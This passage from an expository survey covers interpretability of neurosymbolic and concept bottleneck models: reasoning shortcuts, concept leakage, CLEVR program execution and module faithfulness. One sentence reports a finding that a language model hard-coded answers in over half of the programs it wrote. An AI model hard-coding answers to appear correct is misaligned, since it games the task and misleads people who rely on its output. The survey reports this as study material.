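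A low concept score does not always indicate a shortcut, but it can be strong evidence of one. Takemura and Inoue trained systems on four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If each digit must be read as a number from 0 to 4, three ways of reading the digits fit these sums. All three get 0 and 1 right, but the two wrong ones, the shortcuts, misread every 2, 3 and 4. Two kinds of system, NeurASP and the researchers' own, read about 41% of the test digits correctly. Zeros and ones make up 2,115 of the 5,139 test images of these five digits, also 41%, so these systems had almost certainly learned one of the shortcuts.

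DeepProbLog read only 0.2% of the test images correctly. None of those shortcuts can explain this, since they all read the zeros and ones correctly. When the researchers added the sum 0 + 2 = 2, which leaves only the correct reading, NeurASP rose to 97.4%, but DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%, the score a network would get by always answering 0, because 19.1% of the test images are zeros. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks must have either failed to fit the sums or gone wrong in some other way, but we can't tell which because the paper doesn't report accuracy on the sums for this task.

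Shortcuts are also possible but not inevitable, and Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often they occur in real applications. The available evidence suggests that they are common if nothing prevents them. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on all 100 digit pairs, with a network that saw both digits at once. Of the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut.

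### Remedies and their costs

The example with two sums illustrates how much each remedy can achieve. The right-hand column shows how many of the 60 readings remain after each remedy.

| Added to the two training sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Reconstruction of the images | 36 |
| A second label: is the first digit larger? | 15 |
| A second label: the product | 4 |
| Both second labels | 1 |
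| Concept labels for the 5 and the 3 | 1 |

Training on several tasks at once can rule out some wrong readings, because a reading has to fit every task. Marconato and colleagues state that adding the product leaves only the correct reading here, but three wrong ones survive. Swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sum nor the product. Asking which digit is larger removes these three. In a similar experiment from 2023, training on sums alone gave concept scores of about 0, training on products alone gave 38 to 78, and training on both gave at least 98. This approach requires a second set of labels, and it isn't always obvious which second task would help.

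Designers can add a second network that reconstructs the image from the concepts and some information about style. If the first network labels both a 2 and a 5 as "4", the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. This rules out labelings that merge digits, but not those that give each digit its own wrong label. On the task with even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone left the concept scores close to 0. It also makes the system larger and is hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a complicated background.

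**Treating each object separately.** A network that processes two digits together can output any pair with the right sum. Even when the training data include all 100 pairs, about 5 × 10^78 mappings from true pairs to output pairs give the right sums. If the network classifies each digit separately, only the correct mapping does, because 0 + 0 = 0 identifies the zero and adding zero to each other digit identifies the rest. In the 2023 experiment on all 100 pairs, this change reduced the share of runs with shortcuts to zero. It requires a way to isolate each object, which is easy for digits in separate images but not for pedestrians in traffic. It is also not enough when the training data omit many combinations. The systems trained on even and odd pairs already classified each digit separately and still learned shortcuts.

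In the worst case, annotators have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can be right on the labelled combinations and wrong on the others. But some tasks need only a few well-chosen labels. Takemura and colleagues describe one with four symbols and eight possible readings, where two labels are enough to find the right reading. Another approach gives the network a handful of labelled examples of each concept and has it classify new images by their similarity to those examples. This works only if the network's internal representations of images of the same concept are similar.

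Designers can sometimes add a rule instead of labels. If the program forbids red and green lights at the same time, the network can no longer classify a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. This works only if the training data includes such scenes and the designers think of the rule. They can't add a rule for arithmetic, because the rules of addition are already complete.

The 2026 overview compares ten kinds of remedy across several tasks. Concept labels prevented every shortcut on the digit sums and on two sets of artificial scenes. On BDD-OIA, none of the four remedies tested has done so, and nobody has evaluated the other six.

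Pretrained perception may help, because a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images has probably learned to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, which appear in captions about different situations. Marconato and colleagues expect this kind of training to work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks. But they cite evidence that such models miss some basic visual concepts, and that prompted models can produce badly grounded symbols that still lead to correct answers. Marra and colleagues add that a system that takes its concepts from a pretrained model may inherit that model's conceptual errors.

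### Networks that signal doubt

If designers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the network uncertain about the concepts it affects. If a trace gave "red light" and "pedestrian" 50% each, the user would at least know not to rely on either. In practice, networks tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly.

One reason is that many systems treat concepts as independent given the image. Suppose an image shows a street with one pedestrian, and the network assigns a 50% probability to a red light and 50% to a pedestrian. If the two are treated as independent, there is a 25% chance that neither is present, so the program gives "go" a probability of 25%. Training penalises this, since the correct label is "stop". The network can avoid the penalty by giving one concept a probability of 100%, even if it is the wrong one.

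A method called bears avoids this by training several networks to learn different shortcuts. One might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. Both stop the car, so their average does too. Their labels differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights, so the average is uncertain only about the concepts that the training data leave ambiguous. Marconato and colleagues say that five to ten networks are enough, but training and running them takes more computation than using one.

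NeSyDM needs only one network. It starts with every concept value hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later values can depend on earlier ones. After it fills in "red light", it can lower the probability of "pedestrian" without raising that of "go". According to the overview, NeSyDM's confidence matches its accuracy at least as closely as it does for bears, and its concepts are at least as accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data.

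Both methods show a user which concept names to distrust and help annotators decide what to label first, but neither corrects the concepts. Designers can also make a rougher check without any concept labels by training a few networks independently and comparing their concepts. If the networks agree on the final labels but not on the concepts, at least some of them have learned a shortcut. Agreement on the concepts is weaker evidence that they are correct, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

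### When the system learns the rules too

So far the program has been fixed and correct. Some systems also learn the program, often as a weighted sum of the concepts. They can learn a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but the decisions fit the training labels.

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a system must say whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A joint shortcut gets all the training pairs right but outputs −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. This could happen if the network reduced every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, and the system learned to subtract the second number from the first. The training pairs would correctly give 0, 0 and 1, but the new pair would give 0 − 1 = −1. If the correct rule were fixed in advance,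 reducing the digits to 0 and 1 in the same way would still give the right answer.

Some joint errors are harmless. If a system swaps the names "4" and "7" throughout its concepts and its rules, a person can swap them back. Renaming can't fix the error if the network has merged two digits into one concept.

Joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and the remedies work less well against them. Even training with concept labels may produce accurate concepts but the wrong rule. In the parity example, a network that read every digit perfectly would have no training label for an even digit followed by an odd one, so the learned rule could do anything with that pair. A person might notice the error if the rule is short enough to read, since subtracting one digit from another clearly doesn't test whether their sum is odd.

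## Bird species and knee X-rays: concepts trained on human labels

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label the concepts as well as the decisions, as concept bottleneck models do. Koh and colleagues tested these models on identifying birds and grading arthritis in knees, with a program stage that also learns from data. Labels still allow leakage, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

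### The birds and the knees

The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. Crowdworkers had labelled each photograph, but their labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If crowdworkers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got that label, even those that hide the wings.

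The knee data contain 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The system predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using radiologists' ratings of ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. These concept labels describe the individual X-ray, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different labels.

Neither program is as readable as the leaf tree. For birds, P adds up weighted concept scores for each species, which takes 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. A user can look up how much black wings count towards "crow", but couldn't work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. For knees, P is itself a small neural network with about 3,150 parameters. A user can see the ten ratings and try changing them, but can't read P as a rule.

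### Three ways to train the two stages

In independent training, P learns from the human concept labels and receives M's predictions only when the system is in use. In sequential training, M learns first and P then learns from M's predictions, so P can adapt to M's weaknesses. If M often confuses brown and grey wings, for instance, P can learn to give wing colour less weight. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise a combined loss, or measure of error:

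$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

The number λ sets how much the concepts count in training. When λ is zero, the system is an end-to-end network. If λ is small, training can change what M's outputs mean whenever that helps the decision.

| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
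| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, measured in grades. Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end network. On birds, using concepts lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The joint model came closest to the end-to-end network, but it is the only one of the three in which training could adjust the concepts to suit the decision.

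M got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same concepts from inside an end-to-end network, the error was 9%. Concepts also helped when backgrounds were misleading. For training, they pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept like black wings, so M is trained on that concept against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with a particular background.

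### Correcting the concepts

To measure the effect of interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows each concept's recorded label. For the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, each correction covered a group of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, partly because the simulated user chose them in random order.

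The bird results overstate how well corrections would work in practice, for two reasons. Real users make mistakes, and the "true" values came from the majority vote, so each correction gave the program information about what is typical of the species as well as what the photograph showed. The knee labels don't have the second problem, so the knee result is better evidence that corrections can work.

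The effect of corrections also depended on how the model was trained. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others. It did best when all ten knee concepts were corrected, because its program had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse after corrections. Replacing the knee program with a single weighted sum made it easier to read but made corrections less effective, and the researchers could not explain why.

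### What a score of 0.7 can carry

The perception model M usually gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. This score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which is called leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have curved beaks, and M scores "curved beak" at 0.9 on every photograph of species A and 0.7 on every photograph of species B. Both scores are above 0.5, so M correctly labels every beak as curved. But the program P can separate the species perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.8, even though both have curved beaks.

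Joint training rewards a network for adjusting concept scores to signal the species. Under the standard logarithmic loss, lowering a correct concept's score from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 0.25 to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues weighted that loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the change adds only 0.0025 to the combined loss. If the lower score lets the classifier tell apart two species it would otherwise have to guess between, the decision loss falls by up to 0.69.

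Suppose a user looks at a bird of species B, sees a curved beak, and sets the score to 1. P then returns species A, so entering a true value has turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on artificial data whose concept labels carried no information about the decision. A model that passed concept scores to the program was still highly accurate, but rounding the scores to yes or no first removed this spurious accuracy.

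*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each of M's outputs to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not forbid other information. In the worst case, the output for "curved beak" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective. This also makes corrections ambiguous, because someone who knows the beak is curved still doesn't know which of many possible values to enter. For birds, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values in the training data to stand for "yes".

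Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each output towards a value determined only by the true concept. In the example, the penalty would pull the outputs for both species together, so P could no longer use them to tell the species apart.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers usually measure leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. H(B) is the initial uncertainty about B. If there are two equally common species, the uncertainty about the species y, H(y), is 1 bit. Both species have curved beaks, so the true concept "curved beak" gives 0 bits about the species, while M's score gives the full 1 bit.

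Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. Leakage about the task is the extra information that a predicted concept ĉ has about the decision y, compared with the true concept c:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the beak example this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Leakage about other concepts compares pairs of predicted concepts with the corresponding pairs of true ones. It uses the overlap R between two quantities, which is the information they share, scaled by how uncertain each one is:

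$$R(A, B) = \frac{I(A; B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

The leakage between concepts i and j is the amount by which the predicted pair overlaps more than the true pair, or zero if it doesn't:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

This would be positive if M scored "curved beak" higher on birds with red wings, even though beak shape and wing colour were unrelated in the labels.

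Two models that classified images of rendered shapes show why accuracy is not enough. Both got every concept and every decision right. When Parisini and colleagues replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, but the model with λ = 0.01 ended up 67 percentage points less accurate than a program trained on the true concepts. Both leakage measures detected the difference.

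Across models trained on the bird data, the accuracy lost in this way correlated with task leakage (0.72) and with leakage between concepts (0.67). The correlations were weaker on a skin-lesion dataset, at 0.49 and 0.41 respectively. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models that passed scores to the program.

These measures each cover one concept or one pair at a time, so they can miss information that several scores carry together. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead estimate I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the decision that all the scores together add once every true concept is known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare how well the two predict the decision. On synthetic data, the estimate generally fell as they put in less leakage.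 But it depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, although I(y; ĉ | c) itself cannot be.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that the concepts explain the decision. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had task leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. The energy-based model's score was lower because it predicted the decision from the image rather than from its concepts.

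### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how well birds can be identified from the concepts alone by training several classifiers on the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier got the species right 37.5% of the time, whereas concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The labels contain mistakes, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

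The majority vote is part of the problem. The species-level labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, or 84% where the crowdworkers were most certain. A network that output only the features visible in a photograph would therefore often disagree with the species-level labels. This makes the 97% concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues obtained less reassuring, because a network can only score that high by filling in features typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. It could even identify the species first and then output that species' list of concepts.

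To find out where the extra information enters, the researchers limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on, then tried to identify the species from the scores alone.

| Area available to each score | Concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

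With 33-pixel patches, most concepts were still correct, but species accuracy fell to roughly the level the human labels support. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the part of the bird that a concept describes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the networks differed in more than patch size. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 71%.

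Small patches didn't ensure that M used the right part of the image. When M was trained on species-level labels, its predictions of concepts about the body, wings and tail depended mostly on the bird's head, which is very useful for recognising a species. Training on labels for individual photographs made this dependence much weaker.

Rounding the scores to yes or no worked on the artificial data but barely helps here. For a joint model trained on species-level labels, rounding reduced the accuracy of predicting species from the concepts only from 69.0% to 68.5%. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers, one per concept, is long enough to identify a species by itself.

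Concept embedding models make inspection harder still. They show the user a score for each concept, but the program uses a list of numbers that also represents the concept. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a user would hardly notice. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

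### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every feature they will need. If no concept records whether an animal has scales, a program limited to the concepts may be unable to identify reptiles. To be accurate, a model with incomplete concepts needs leakage to supply the missing information.

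Parisini and colleagues use a similar situation to argue the opposite. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes information about spread, a doctor can neither follow the model's reasoning nor safely correct the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage could not fully explain the right treatment either, and would recommend the wrong one more often.

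In an experiment on birds, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 concepts. An independently trained model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the species. A hybrid model, whose program also received 500 unlabelled numbers from the image, identified 73.3%, and its concepts were about as accurate as the first model's.

Hybrid models of this size normally respond poorly to corrections, since the program can rely on the unlabelled numbers instead of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a term to the loss that penalises wrong decisions made when all the concepts are set to their true values. With this term, corrections improved the hybrid model's accuracy. Its program also relied on mostly the same concepts as the model with little leakage. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31. Two versions of the model with little leakage,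 trained from different random starts, shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.01 with that model.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be both accurate and correctable, but weaker evidence that its decisions can be explained. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that critics rarely define the interpretability they say leakage destroys, and that even a partial explanation is useful. But the hybrid model gains about 26 percentage points, presumably from unnamed numbers. A reader who sees only the five largest weights can't tell how much 500 smaller ones add up to. For many of the birds the model classifies correctly, the trace must omit something the decision needed.

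### When users correct only some concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra values must contain any information in the image that is relevant to the decision but missing from the concepts (sufficiency), and the information about each concept must be in the part that a correction replaces (localisation). The paper presents both conditions as necessary for a model to be accurate and correctable, and adds that the program must also use the values properly.

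A toy example shows why the conditions aren't enough. Suppose the decision is whether a beak is curved. M sometimes misreads the beak, but an extra value switches on whenever it does, and P reverses the reading when that value is on. Every decision is right, and both conditions hold. But if a user corrects a misreading, the extra value stays on, so P reverses the corrected reading and gets the decision wrong.

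In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved more generally that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

They also tested what happens when users correct only some of the concepts, as most users would. They built 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point was higher than before the first correction.

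| Training of the hybrid model | Change in loss after all corrections | Harmful orders | Species accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0198 | not given here | 77.9% |
| With Espinosa Zarlenga's term | −0.0019 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With a further penalty for harmful steps | not given here | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term made it safe, on average, to correct every concept, but in nearly every order of corrections, the model at some point did worse than it had with none. A further penalty, applied whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss, reduced this problem with little effect on accuracy, although about half of the orders were still harmful.

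The harm was usually small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, the worst point in a sequence of corrections raised the loss by an average of 0.0054, and the further penalty reduced this to 0.0004. The count of harmful orders includes even tiny increases, and a real user would probably start with the concepts that look most wrong instead of choosing at random. But these are averages over many photographs, so they can hide larger harm to individual decisions. Harm also increased as the concept sets left out more of the information needed to identify the species, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage. The results don't weaken the case for accuracy, but a user can't assume that each true correction will help.

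### Concepts labelled by other models

Designers can use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to label the concepts in an image instead of paying people to do it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with reference labels on birds, celebrity faces and simple rendered shapes. Quality varied widely. On birds, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of those that were there. On the rendered shapes, the corresponding figures for the best labeller, CLIP, were only 32% and 30%.

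The decisions could be accurate even when the concepts were not. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with one trained on CLIP's labels. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Source of concept labels | Decision score (F1) | Concept score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | Reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rendered shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | Reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 |
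| Celebrity faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | Reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, so the lowest concept scores are hard to trust, and the differences between models are more informative than the exact figures. A model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did much better on bird concepts (0.79) but somewhat worse on species (0.60). Newer vision-language models may well produce better labels, but better labels alone would not prevent leakage, because the models trained on reference labels leaked too.

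Some systems work even when the concept names are nonsense. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in a system called VLG-CBM with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". In the examples shown, the system still identified birds correctly from one or two of these concepts. This happened because the labelling procedure considered only the concepts assigned to the image's known species. If "bird pizza" is on the list for only one species, only photographs of that species can receive the label, so the phrase becomes a second name for the species.

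A classifier can also be accurate with random concepts if it has enough of them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested random concepts on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten categories. A model that arranges concepts in a hierarchy to limit leakage still reached 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and an ordinary flat model scored even higher.

Even sensible concepts may not provide a stable explanation. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used GPT-3, a language model, to write a list of more than 4,000 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A model built with a second generated list was almost as accurate as the first (71.89% compared with 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. Both explanations of a photograph may be reasonable, because most objects have many recognisable features,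 but the models' accuracy is too similar to give a user a reason to prefer one.

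## Questions about rendered scenes, answered by running a program

The classifiers for leaves, birds and knees each apply one program to every image. Visual question answering, in which a system receives an image and a question about it, needs a new program for each question, because counting the cubes takes different steps from naming the colour of a sphere. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a second neural network to write these programs and ordinary code to run them.

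They tested the system mainly on 100,000 computer-drawn scenes and about a million generated questions from Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues' *CLEVR* (2016). The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Each scene contains three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds.

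### One question, step by step

The system has three parts. The perception stage finds the objects and lists the shape, size, material, colour and position of each. It was trained on 4,000 fully labelled scenes. The question parser, also a network, translates the question into a program, which is a sequence of steps. It was trained first on 270 questions paired with correct programs, then on questions paired only with answers, where it was rewarded whenever its program produced the right answer. The executor is plain Python code that carries out 40 kinds of step, such as keeping only the red objects or counting those that remain.

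In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, the question mentions a grey ball of the same size as the cylinder and asks for the ball's material. The perception stage produces this list (positions omitted):

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | sphere | rubber | grey |
| 2 | small | cube | metal | grey |
| 3 | large | cylinder | rubber | grey |
| 4 | large | sphere | metal | red |
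| 5 | small | sphere | metal | red |
| 6 | small | cube | rubber | yellow |

The parser writes a program of eight steps, and the executor runs them in order:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Keep the cylinders | 3 |
| Check that only one object is left | 3 |
| Find the other objects of the same size | 1, 4 |
| Keep the grey ones | 1 |
| Keep the spheres | 1 |
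| Check that only one object is left | 1 |
| Report its material | rubber |

Anyone can follow this without knowing how the networks work. To check it against the picture, a user needs 15 of the 24 entries in the first table: every shape, every size, the colours of objects 1 and 4, and the material of object 1. A mistake in the yellow cube's material would not change the answer.

Suppose the perception stage had misread the cylinder as small. The fourth step would return objects 2, 5 and 6. The only grey one would be a cube, so no sphere would be left and the last step would have no object to report on. When a step doesn't get the type of input it needs, Yi and colleagues' system picks at random from the possible answers to the final step. With two materials, the guess would be right half the time, and you could tell it was a guess only by reading the trace. Correcting the cylinder's size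 and rerunning the program would give "rubber" for the right reason.

### How far the transparency goes

The system answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people recruited online. Yi and colleagues write that running a program gives "full transparency to the reasoning process". That fairly describes the executor, but the two networks that supply its input are as opaque as any other neural networks.

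They demonstrated the problem themselves with a variant of CLEVR. In the training scenes, every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. A second test set swapped the two sets of colours between the shapes.

| System | Same colours as in training | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues' system | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Same system, with a shape network that sees only greyscale images | 99.6% | 98.4% |
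| FiLM, an end-to-end network | 98.3% | 78.8% |

The perception stage had learned to identify shapes by their colour. The shape labels it was trained on were all correct, but colour perfectly separated cubes from cylinders in the training scenes, so it could match the labels without using the outlines. When the colours were swapped, the readable system did worse than the end-to-end network. Concept labels therefore preserve a concept's intended meaning only if the training images vary that concept independently of other features.

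However, the fault was easy to repair because the system was split into parts. A user who saw "cube" in the trace beside a picture of a grey cylinder would know which output was wrong. The researchers replaced the network that recognised shapes and left the parser and executor unchanged.

The parser can go wrong too. With 500 annotated programs, it reproduced the reference program for 88% of questions, but 270 were enough to get 99.8% of the answers right. Some correct answers must therefore have come from programs that differed from the reference. In the one example that Yi and colleagues print, the parser only adds a redundant step that compares the result with the full list of objects. An earlier system, IEP, recovered only half of the reference programs even with 9,000 annotated programs, and it tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the correct answer.

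### Why drawn scenes suit the method

CLEVR removes most of the difficulties a designer would face elsewhere. The software that draws each scene also supplies perfect labels for it. Every object belongs to one of 96 kinds and is at least partly visible, and "behind" has an exact geometric definition. The questions are generated from programs, so the executor has all the steps they need. Johnson and colleagues warned that a system built by hand with knowledge of this world might do well on it but "will not generalize to real-world settings".

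Yi and colleagues' system was less accurate when only the questions changed. When people wrote their own questions about CLEVR scenes, it answered at most 67.8% correctly.

Changing the images also lowers accuracy. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the blocks with rendered vehicles such as cars, buses and bicycles. Systems were trained on vehicles with plain surfaces and tested on vehicles with patterned surfaces and parts in different colours. The accuracy of Yi and colleagues' design fell from 95.2% to 73.1%, while that of mDETR, a large pretrained network without separate program steps, fell only from 93.4% to 79.7%. On GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs, the design scored 39.6% and mDETR 61.7%. mDETR had the advantage of pretraining on 1.3 million pairs of images and text, so the 22-point gap can't be attributed to readable steps alone.

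The program stage works well on photographs. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) use the same overall design but write the executor as logical rules. For example, one rule lets an object through the "green" step if it passed the previous step and is green. CLEVR's rendered scenes take 72 rules and GQA's photographs only 60. Given a perfect description of the photograph and the question, the GQA rules always produce the right answer. Getting that description is the hard part. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, and its scenes contain people, clothes and sports equipment instead of CLEVR's 96 kinds of block.

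Eiter and colleagues also prompt language models to add rules when new kinds of question appear, then test the additions on examples. People can read these rules once and reuse them for every question. Letting a model write a whole program for each question is riskier. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the programs Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote this way for algorithmic tasks had the answer hard-coded.

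### When the steps are networks as well

Designers can avoid fixed lists of attributes by making each step a small network. To decide whether all the dogs in a picture are black, such a neural module network might run

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In this program, which looks like one of Yi and colleagues', "find", "filter" and "count" are names that a designer gave to networks, and training usually corrects only the final answer. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, by Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), lies between the two designs. Like Yi and colleagues' system, it builds a list of objects and runs a program on it, but it describes each object with learned numbers and learns its concepts from questions and answers, without concept labels.

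Modules seem to help people understand a system. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, showed human evaluators the intermediate outputs of several systems on CLEVR. The evaluators understood the modular network's procedure better than the other systems' and could better predict when it would succeed or fail. But a module's output can look sensible even if the module isn't performing the operation it is named for.

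Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested the names directly. Their main task, NLVR2, gives a system two photographs and a sentence, and asks whether the sentence is true. They supplied the correct program each time, so that a parsing mistake could not count against the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around whatever each module should have selected: all the dogs for "find[dogs]", only the black ones for "filter[black]". A module's box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and it overlapped sufficiently with an expert's box. (The shared area had to be more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.)

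The researchers calculated an F1 score for each example and averaged the results. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among boxes that a separate detector had proposed.

| Version | Answers correct | Faithfulness of modules (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting network that cannot see the image | 69.6% | 0.28 |
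| Same, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with pretrained "find" and "filter" | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was the least faithful. In the dog example, a basic network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module missed one of the dogs because it was also doing part of the filtering.

The first of three changes that helped was to weaken the counting module. If "count" has access to the image, it can find and count the dogs itself, and training does little to teach "find" to locate them. A module that only adds up the probabilities it receives can count correctly only if the earlier modules are correct.

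The second change was to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. Modern language networks represent a word together with its context, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include "red". In one case, "find[llamas]" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module searched for llamas that were eating.

The researchers also trained the "find" and "filter" steps in advance on photographs in which the correct objects were marked. These marks work like the concept labels for birds and knees, but they came from another dataset.

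Together, the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. But 0.47 is still far from 0.89, and scores varied widely. The score for "find[dogs]" averaged 0.71, while "find" scored 0.05 on safety pins. "Relocate", which moves from one object to a related one, did not improve (0.27 before, 0.21 after), perhaps because it often has to select small things such as tongues and spots.

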